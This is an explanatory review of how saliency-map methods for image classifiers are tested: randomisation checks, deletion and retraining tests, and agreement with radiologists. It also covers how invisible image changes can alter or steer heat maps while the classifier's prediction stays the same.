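Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two versions of the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the simpler version, the tester makes a map from a trained network, then replaces the learned weights with random numbers in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the pixels. The tester makes a new map of the same image at each stage. Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, took 17 stages. By the last stage all the learned weights are gone, so a map that still looks the same cannot have depended on them.

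In the other version, Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, then trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The tester compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method gave the same map for a CT scan whether the network was trained on true or shuffled diagnoses, that map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

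Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both versions of the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Training on shuffled labels did change the guided backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit. Someone who saw only those maps could easily have accepted them.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on the measurement. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of the network had become random, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used is rank correlation. It puts the $n$ pixels of each map in order and records how many places, $d$, each pixel moves between the two orders:

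$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four pixels have attributions of 8, −6, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 8, 6, −2 and −1 after it. Without the signs, the order is unchanged and the rank correlation is 1. With the signs, the second pixel moves from last place to second and the third moves from second to last, so the correlation is 0.2. In the test on photographs, the signed correlation for integrated gradients fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the unsigned correlation remained high.

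A digit's shape remains visible in an integrated gradients map even when the network's weights are random, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ does not depend on the network. With a black baseline, this factor is 0 across the digit's black background, so the map is also 0 there and the digit stands out.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran the same photographs through an edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt changes in brightness and uses no classifier. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

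A single-layer network shows how a gradient map can outline an object even if the network's weights are random. The network slides a filter of three by three weights over the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Each pixel feeds into nine units, and its gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to the active ones. Inside an evenly coloured area, these nine units are all in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the sum changes and the outline appears in the map. Viewers who see a bird's outline there may well take it as evidence that the classifier recognised the bird.

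### Disputes over the randomisation test

A method can fail this test without ignoring the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a map from an untrained network may mark the digit, just as a correct map should. Many ImageNet photographs also show one object in the centre.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which trained and untrained networks ought to give different maps. In one, the network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture joined a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, to one from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, marking only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for an untrained one.

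Their evidence consists of a few example maps, and the network for the paired photographs was right only about 77% of the time. This is still enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the network has learned, but it is less help to someone with an ordinary photo classifier. If that classifier's maps look the same with and without training, they cannot show what it learned, whatever the reason for the similarity.

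Software may lose some of the information when it draws the map. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, made guided backpropagation maps for pairs of classes that appeared in the same photograph. Almost the same pixels had non-zero attributions in both maps, but the average attribution differed by up to 80%. Rescaling each map to the full range of colours hides this difference. Gu and Tresp divided each map by its total, one colour channel at a time, and subtracted one map from the other. The result marked different features for different classes.

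Gu and Tresp also kept the network fixed and changed its answer. They altered images too slightly for a person to see, which led the network VGG-16 to choose a wrong class, and made maps for the classes it predicted before and after the change. The maps from existing methods looked the same, and only their own subtracted maps differed. They judged this by eye and were testing their own method, so the comparison is not strong evidence that theirs is the best. But a map that looks the same for a right answer and a wrong one doesn't explain why the answer changed.

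A method can also pass the randomisation test for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly when they randomised the weights. Yet these methods clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when the researchers covered highly ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blur. Part of the explanation lies in SSIM, a common measure of how similar two pictures are. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, it multiplies a term that compares their averages by a term for how far their values rise and fall together:

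$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is about 0 and the fraction is very small, so a random-number generator would do extremely well on the test. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which may explain some of their success on the test.

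Randomising the upper layers also leaves some of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to survive. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and the next layer gives every unit a random weight drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have shortcuts that carry information past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

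Binder and colleagues sensibly conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on the map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. A tester should keep the signs of the attributions and repeat the randomisation with different random numbers. It also helps to put an edge detector and a map of pure noise through the same procedure. The edge detector will fail and the noise will pass, which shows that a pass proves little.

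Researchers still sometimes read too much into a passed randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low rank correlation between a transformer's maps before and after randomisation. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but noise would also have given a low correlation.

### A network that cannot use part of the image

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test, but it can colour parts of an image that have no effect on the score. This happens because it averages the gradients within each feature map, which gives every cell the same weight. Suppose a feature map has two cells, each with an activation of 4, and the rest of the network multiplies the top cell by 1 and the bottom cell by 0. The gradients are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to both cells, although the bottom one contributes nothing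 to the score. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient, assigns 4 to the top cell and 0 to the bottom one.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a realistic network. They took a version of VGG-16 whose final grid has 14 rows and permanently set all the weights leading out of the bottom nine to 0. Each cell in the grid draws on a wide area of the image, so the top five rows still receive information from well below them. The network is cut off only from a strip 54 pixels high at the bottom, or 24% of the image. After training on ImageNet, it ranked the right class first for 66.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

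They then made two sets of images, one by combining pairs of ImageNet photographs and the other with an image generator. Each image shows two objects of the same class, one of them in the blind strip. They scored each map by dividing the size of the attributions in the strip by the size of the whole map, so a correct map scores 0. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared attributions.

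| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A map with the same attribution everywhere would score about 49, the square root of 24%, so these numbers (multiplied by 100) are not the percentage of colour in the strip. Grad-CAM scores well below that, so it concentrates on the part that the network uses, but it still colours some of the object in the strip. EigenCAM scores higher than the uniform map.

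Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related result for a simple network with random weights whose later layers cannot use the lower half of the grid. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image contains something the filters can respond to, even in the unused half. The experiment matters because the proof does not cover trained networks.

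This check is more decisive than randomisation because the tester knows the right answer for one region. A failure proves that the method can colour parts of an image that the classifier never used, but not that it has done so in a particular map from an ordinary network. For example, many networks, including ResNets, average each final feature map before computing the class scores. Every cell in a feature map then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients at that layer.

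HiResCAM's perfect score was also certain in advance, because multiplying by a gradient of 0 always gives 0. The score is therefore no evidence that the colours in the rest of the image are right.

### Removing pixels in the map's order

The deletion test uses the actual classifier and removes pixels from ordinary photographs, starting with the highest-ranked. If those pixels matter most to the class score, it should fall sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve of scores.

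In this invented example, the tester removes a quarter of the pixels at a time:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in the map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Score, in random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The area is the mean of the average scores in the four intervals. For the map's order, this is (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 4, or about 0.29. For the random order, it is (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.15) / 4, or about 0.54. The map's area means little without this comparison, because some classifiers lose confidence as soon as a few pixels are missing, and any map would then get a low area. Ranking the pixels with an edge detector gives a tougher comparison than random order.

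The insertion test instead starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher area is better. In a further variation, Gu and Tresp altered photographs to fool the network, then disturbed the pixels that the map marked as evidence for the wrong class and checked whether the network returned to the right answer. Their subtracted maps restored the network's accuracy better than the other methods did.

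The main objection to all these tests is that an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) explains that the output may change because the image is unfamiliar, even if the removed pixels were not important. For example, the networks that Rosenzweig and colleagues tested classified heavily masked photographs as puzzles. Binder and colleagues replaced patches with blurred copies to keep the colours while removing the texture. They acknowledge that the images still become partly implausible and that a different replacement would give different measurements.

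### Retraining on the damaged images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a way around this problem, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels in the images with a constant value, trains a new network on the modified images and measures its accuracy. The replaced pixels are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network was trained on images that contain them.

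If accuracy falls, the removed pixels contained information that the new network could not find elsewhere. If it stays the same, the map may have chosen unimportant pixels, or the rest of the image may contain the same information. When several features are exact copies, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

ROAR takes a lot of computing. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each. Those 120 runs were too many for ImageNet, so the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. Grad-CAM did much better than integrated gradients. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* (2021) reported similar results on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, whereas with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the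 pixels were removed.

Grad-CAM may have done well more because its maps are smooth blobs than because they are faithful to the classifier. The researchers who ran the 2021 tests suspected this, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, which had done slightly worse than Grad-CAM, and the gap closed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test, probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. When the test removes scattered pixels, the new network can infer the missing values from their neighbours, but it cannot do so when a whole blob is missing.

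ROAR also tests a retrained network, so it doesn't directly measure a map's fidelity to the original classifier. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map ranks the tag first. When the tester removes the tag and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy may hardly drop and the faithful map will appear to have failed. Removing pixels can also leak information. If a map marks exactly the pixels of the horse, removing them leaves a horse-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise.

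The deletion test is therefore better for checking a map of an existing classifier, even though it gives the classifier unfamiliar images, as long as the tester tries more than one replacement for the missing pixels. ROAR is more useful for finding which pixels contain information about the labels.

### Comparing the map with experts' outlines

In medicine, one way to test heat maps is to compare them with where specialists see the evidence. Researchers did this for seven heat-map methods on 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Three other radiologists outlined them independently, so that the researchers could compare how well the maps matched the experts with how well the experts matched each other.

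The main measure was intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist marked 100 squares and the map marked 300, with 80 in common, they would cover 320 squares in total. The score would be 80/320, or 0.25, even though the map would include most of the radiologist's region. A more lenient measure, the hit rate, counts how often the map's highest point falls inside the radiologist's outline.

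Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% worse. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% worse, but for two findings Grad-CAM overlapped more with the reference than the radiologists did. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, perhaps partly because its resolution is low. Its grid is 14 cells across and a typical X-ray is about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell covers roughly 140 pixels in each direction.

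A mismatch may come from the classifier rather than the heat-map method. The classifier in these tests was very good at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, yet the map's highest point fell on the device only about 36% of the time. The method may have put the colour in the wrong place, or the classifier may have relied on something else that tends to accompany a device. Overlap scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. For example, a classifier might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would then mark the drain and score close to 0 against an outline of the collapsed area, while a less faithful map that happened to mark the lung would score higher.

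A good match can also be misleading. The heart is in much the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, so a program that always coloured that area would closely match outlines of enlarged hearts without using the classifier.

*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) reports a worse result for three-dimensional scans. A radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which system had made them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked its core. This is a good reason not to use this combination of network and method to guide doctors to lesions, but it doesn't show whether the network or the method needs fixing.

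Because this comparison measures plausibility, its results are easier to interpret once the other checks have shown whether the method follows the classifier.

### Conflicting results, and maps for absent objects

Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test, beats integrated gradients when testers cover patches with blur, and does badly after retraining. Such conflicts are common. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, compared methods and metrics in a series of experiments and concluded that existing evaluations do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison, because each one relies on implicit assumptions. The deletion test, for instance, assumes that the score of a damaged photograph still means something, and the use of ROAR to judge fidelity assumes that a new network will rely on the same cues as the old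 one. Averaging the results into an overall ranking would only hide these assumptions. It is better to choose a check whose assumptions are reasonable for the classifier in question. (Whether any of these metrics predicts how useful a map is to people is another matter.)

In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) examined maps requested for objects that are not in the image. They mainly studied models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. When they entered "sheep" for a photograph of a horse and a dog, the maps often coloured the animals that were there.

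In a test on 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, Grad-CAM on CLIP had an overlap score of 44.7 out of 100 when the text named an object in the image and 33.8 when it named an absent one. For CheferCAM, a method designed for transformers, the corresponding scores on SigLIP were 37.7 and 36.7, so the text made almost no difference to the score.

Their explanation starts from the way these models represent text. CLIP converts each text into a vector of length 1, and related words get vectors that point in similar directions. If the map depends linearly on this vector, which is at least approximately true of many methods, the map $V_B$ for an absent object B contains a share of the map $V_A$ for a present object A:

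$$V_B = \cos(\theta_{AB})\,V_A + V_{B\perp A}$$

$\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two text vectors, and $V_{B\perp A}$ is the map for the part of B's vector that is perpendicular to A's. The cosine averages 0.59 over all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. For a typical pair, the map for the absent object therefore includes the map for the present one at more than half strength.

Bilgiç and colleagues propose removing from the text vector whatever it shares with a list of related concepts before making the map. For Grad-CAM on CLIP, this raised the overlap by 6.8 points for objects in the image and by 0.4 points for absent ones. The gap between the two widened in all nine combinations of method and model, but in four of them the overlap for absent objects also rose.

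They call the coloured sheep a hallucination in the explanation, but the same algebra applies to the model's own score. CLIP's score for "sheep" is a product of the text vector and the image vector, so it also contains a share of the score for "horse". A map that colours the horse may therefore accurately show where the score for "sheep" came from, while the corrected map explains a different score. Rescaling the map also hides how weak the score for "sheep" may be.

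The idea also works as a quick test for a classifier with fixed classes. The tester makes one map for the predicted class and another for a class that is plainly absent, and draws both on the same colour scale. If the two maps look alike, the map for the predicted class has the same fault as the husky map in Rudin's example.

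## Testing the map against small changes to the image

A heat map can depend on the classifier and still change completely when someone adds noise to the image that is too faint to see. To test for this, the tester alters the image slightly, confirms that the classifier gives the same answer, makes a new map and compares it with the original. The test requires no retraining and no experts. Researchers began to measure such changes in 2017, a year after Lipton's warning about single pixels, and their results started a dispute about whether the heat map or the classifier was at fault.

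### Same label, same-looking image, different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call a map fragile if someone can make a second image that looks the same and gets the same label, but has a substantially different map. They search for such an image by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(M(x),\, M(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

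Here $M(x)$ is the map for image $x$, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $D$ measures how much the two maps differ. The first condition limits the change in any one pixel value to $\epsilon$. Each map is divided by its total before the comparison, so only the relative importance of the pixels counts.

The search takes 300 steps. At each step, a program works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the maps differ more, moves every value by 0.5 in that direction and pulls back any that have gone past the limit. Of the images that still get the original label, it keeps the one whose map has changed most. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of $D$. One measures how much attribution the pixels that originally ranked highest lose, another measures how far the map's centre of mass moves, and the third measures how much attribution falls in a region chosen in advance.

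They ran the search on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. The maps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's output with its output for a reference image. They compared maps by rank correlation and by the overlap between the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels, about 2% of the image. As a control, they moved each pixel value up or down by $\epsilon$ at random.

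Random changes of size 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left an average overlap in top pixels of less than 30% for all three methods. The maps changed less than this figure suggests, because two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top pixels, and a pixel counts as lost even if the highlight has only moved to the next one. The overall shape of the maps did not change much. The result therefore gives some reassurance that the maps can show which region mattered, but not which pixels.

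The computed changes altered the maps far more, and they moved the highlighted region. SqueezeNet recognised a trailer truck in one photograph, and all three methods highlighted the truck. After a disturbance of size 8, the label was the same but the maps highlighted a cloud above the truck. Across the 512 photographs, the predicted class never changed and the confidence did not change significantly. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, and maps of the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb than maps of ImageNet photographs.

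### How a map can flip while the score stays the same

Suppose a classifier takes two pixel values and computes the score $S = \max(10x_1, 10x_2)$, which is ten times the value of the brighter pixel. The pixels are (0.501, 0.499) in image A and (0.499, 0.501) in image B. Each pixel's value differs by 0.002 between the images, about half of one brightness step in a photograph with 256 levels. The score is 5.01 for both images.

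| Calculation | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Integrated gradients from black | (5.01, 0) | (0, 5.01) |
| Covering one pixel with black | (0.02, 0) | (0, 0.02) |
| Shapley value, compared with black | (2.515, 2.495) | (2.495, 2.515) |

Very small changes affect the score only through the brighter pixel, so the gradient switches from one pixel to the other when the other becomes brighter. Integrated gradients also switches, because the two values keep the same proportions as the image fades in from black. The pixel that is brighter in the final image is therefore brighter all along the path, and the method attributes the whole score to it.

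Averaging along a path usually makes the map somewhat less sensitive to small changes in the image, which may be why integrated gradients did best in the tests on SqueezeNet. With a baseline of (0.3, 0), for example, the second pixel overtakes the first only in the last 1% of the path to image B, so the attributions change only from (2.01, 0) to about (1.98, 0.03). With a black baseline, averaging doesn't reduce the sensitivity for this classifier.

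Covering one pixel lowers the output by at most 0.02, because the other is almost as bright. This map also flips, but only between numbers close to 0, so the flip looks dramatic only after rescaling. The Shapley value hardly changes. For image A, the first pixel adds 5.01 if it is switched on first and 0.02 if it is switched on second, which averages 2.515.

### Second derivatives and the size of the image

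Ghorbani and colleagues explain the general case with second derivatives. Let $H$ be the table of rates at which each pixel's gradient changes as each pixel value changes. A small change $\delta$ to the image then alters the gradient map by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

For a linear classifier, $H$ is 0 and every image has the same gradient map. $H$ is also 0 inside each linear region of a ReLU network, and the gradient changes only in jumps at the borders. The formula therefore applies to a smoothed version of the network, in which a curve called softplus replaces the sharp bend in each ReLU. Ghorbani and colleagues also needed this version for their search, because an $H$ of 0 would have given it no slope to follow. They then checked the resulting images on the original network.

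The simplest classifier with any curvature is a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a curve. Its gradient at pixel $i$ is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w_i$, and the proportional change in that gradient is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

$w \cdot \delta$ is largest when $\delta$ adds $\epsilon$ to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracts it from every value with a negative one. It then equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the $d$ weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, each has an absolute value of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the sum is $\sqrt{d}$. This is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 388 for a standard ImageNet image, which has 150,528. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the terms cancel and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$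 in size, however large the image is.

Many invisible changes can therefore add up to a large effect if someone chooses them to work together. This fits the experimental findings that computed changes did much more damage than random ones and that small images were harder to disturb.

But the one-unit model cannot explain how the highlight moved from the truck to the cloud. The right-hand side of the formula is the same for every pixel, so all the attributions grow or shrink in the same proportion, and the map divided by its total stays the same.

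The pattern can change only if the network has more than one unit. The gradient of a network with one hidden layer is a mixture of its units' weight patterns, in proportions that depend on the image. For example, the max classifier can be written with two units, as $10x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 - 10x_2)$. The first unit contributes (0, 10) to the gradient, and the second contributes (10, −10) only when it is active. The second unit is active for image A, so the gradient is (10, 0), but inactive for image B, which leaves (0, 10).

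In a model with several units, the image change that disturbs the map most can differ from the one that changes the score most. In the one-unit model they are the same, so disturbing the map also changes the score. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the two changes generally have different directions in a simple two-layer network. They also measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be perpendicular.

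### Steering the map towards a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that it is possible to choose the new map in advance. They looked for the change to the image that minimises

$$\|M(x+\delta) - M_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|^2$$

The first term makes the map more like the target. The second keeps all the network's outputs $F$ close to their original values, not just its top answer, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. In one example, an altered photograph of a dog produced the heat map of a cat. In another, the heat map displayed a message saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

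The test used the network VGG-16 and 100 photographs for each of six methods: gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and a method called PatternAttribution. Every photograph kept its class after the change, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. Guided backpropagation failed even though its maps hardly change when someone randomises the network's weights, so a method can be insensitive to the classifier and still be sensitive to invisible changes in the image.

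Their explanation is geometric. All the images with a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, moving an image a short way along it can change the gradient's direction a lot while the score stays the same. For the max classifier, the images that score 5.01 lie on two straight lines that meet in a corner at (0.501, 0.501). Image A is just below the corner and image B is just to the left of it. The path from A to B along these lines is only 0.004 long, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

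Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn:

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,q)$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to a length of 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, and $d(p,q)$ is the distance between two images along the surface. The curvature is infinite at a ReLU's corner, so the theorem sets no finite limit there. One remedy smooths the corners to make the curvature finite. The theorem covers only gradient maps, but the other five methods were also vulnerable in the experiments.

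Newer models have the same problem. *eXIAA* (2025) describes small changes to ImageNet photographs that altered the heat maps of a transformer, ViT-B/16, as well as those of the older ResNet-18. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) introduces an attack on vision-language models such as CLIP that redirects the heat map to a chosen region without changing the prediction. The attacker does not have to alter the model but does need access to its gradients, which anyone can compute for CLIP because its weights can be downloaded.

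These attacks matter when the person supplying an image has a reason to mislead whoever reads the map. But the noise in a hospital scanner is not optimised to change the map, so tests with ordinary noise are better evidence about everyday use.

### Measuring stability around one image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure stability by comparing how far the map moves with how far the image moves. For each image, they search its neighbourhood for the largest value of this ratio:

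$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|M(x') - M(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

Images A and B are about 0.0028 apart and their gradient maps are about 14.1 apart, so the distance between the maps is 5,000 times the distance between the images. For the Shapley values, it is only 10 times the distance between the images.

Covering one pixel also gives a ratio of 10, but only because its attributions are small. If a tester divides each map by its largest attribution, the ratio for covering becomes 500, the same as for the gradient, while the ratio for the Shapley values is about 4. The ratio grows tenfold if all the attributions do, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless. Comparisons between methods therefore make sense only if their maps are on a common scale.

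In their best-known example, a ResNet classified a photograph of a dog as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. A search found an almost indistinguishable photograph with a probability of 0.7307 and a very different gradient map. The search was too slow to repeat on more than a few full-size photographs, so the example shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Handwritten digits allowed more tests. Ordinary random noise barely changed the class probability, but the maps varied considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. In worst-case searches on 100 digits, LIME was again especially unstable, even though it had only 40 trials per image, compared with 200 for the gradient methods. More trials could have raised LIME's measured instability but not lowered it.

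LIME's maps can change for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. A slight change to the image can move the borders of the segments LIME divides it into. LIME also relies on randomly altered copies of the image, so two runs on the same photograph may differ. A test of any method with a random element should therefore start with two runs on the unaltered image. If those two maps differ from each other as much as the original image's map differs from the altered image's, the second difference can't be attributed to the alteration.

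### Changing how the image is coded

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a way to change heat maps while leaving both the picture and the classifier's decisions exactly as they were. They trained a network on handwritten digits in which 0 stood for black and 1 for white. They then made a second version for digits coded from −1 to 0. Adding a constant $m$ to every input would normally change the total in each first-layer unit, but an adjustment to the unit's bias cancels this:

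$$w \cdot (x+m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

All the later calculations are therefore the same, and the two networks give every digit the same scores. Their gradient maps are also identical.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the maps differ between the two codings, even though the gradients are the same. Suppose the gradient is 3 both at a black background pixel and at a white pixel in the digit. In the first coding, where black is 0 and white is 1, the attributions are 0 for the background and 3 for the digit. In the second, where black is −1 and white is 0, they are −3 for the background and 0 for the digit. The highlight moves from the digit to the background, although nothing about the decision has changed.

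Integrated gradients has the same problem if the baseline is all zeros, because 0 means black in one coding and white in the other. A black baseline gave identical maps in this test. But when Kindermans and colleagues used a checkered pattern as the constant, the pattern appeared in the maps even with the baseline set to the lowest pixel value.

Part of this problem comes from treating the baseline as a number instead of a picture. If the tester adds the same constant to both the image and the baseline, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the map, even with the checkered pattern. This matters in practice because software for ImageNet classifiers often subtracts the average colour from each image first, so a baseline of zeros represents a brownish grey picture, not a black one.

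### Ordinary noise and newer networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of 13 methods on eight networks. They disturbed each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs three times and recorded the largest change in the map. Of the four networks shown here, ResNet-50 is convolutional and the other three are types of transformer. ViT-B/16 relates every patch of the image to every other, Swin-B relates patches within small windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, which takes less computation. Lower numbers mean more stable maps.

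| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

A method that is stable on one network can be very unstable on another. Grad-CAM++, which weights each cell separately, was the most stable method in this table on ResNet-50 and the least stable on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues trace the instability to the method's formula, which divides by a mixture of second and third derivatives. When every patch affects every other, this mixture can come close to 0, which makes the result very large. Integrated gradients, the hardest method to attack on SqueezeNet, was slightly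 less stable than plain gradients on ResNet-50. RISE and LIME both cover parts of the image, but RISE was consistently stable and LIME consistently unstable, so it makes little sense to judge methods of this kind as a group.

These figures are averages from a single run, and a few photographs can dominate them. In a second test on 100 photographs, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a median of 2.03, but one photograph reached 523. Grad-CAM's average on the same network fell from 1.94 to 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues used different software. They attribute the drop to the software and the choice of layer, so a tester should report both. Because they do not state how large the disturbances were, the numbers can only be compared with one another. Even then, the statistical tests supported only large differences, such as RISE's advantage over LIME.

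A nearly uniform map can also score well. Attention rollout on ViT-B/16 had the lowest score, 0.09, and its maps were almost flat. This method multiplies together the weights that determine how much each image patch affects the others. RISE's maps also had similar attributions nearly everywhere, which may explain some of its stability.

Grad-CAM seems to withstand mild, ordinary noise fairly well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests networks that diagnose malaria, reports a rank correlation above 90% between maps made before and after mild corruption. The correlation fell as the corruption grew stronger and the classifiers became less confident. The mild Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is more noise than the random changes that made the SqueezeNet maps lose over 70% of their top pixels. The comparison is loose because smooth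 maps keep their ranking more easily than speckled ones.

*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) reports a similar result. Most of its Grad-CAM maps stayed on the same part of the image at noise levels of 0.05 and 0.10 and began to shift at 0.15. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a visual comparison of four images, and the network was designed to resist noise.

### Whether the map or the classifier is at fault

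Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the maps made before and after the disturbance differ because the network itself is fragile. They do not conclude that the heat-map methods are broken, because each gradient map correctly describes the image it was made from. Dombrowski and colleagues also attribute the difference to the network, specifically to its curvature, and *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes this as the conclusion of recent research. Others see instability as a technical failure of the explanation method. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) lists studies on both sides.

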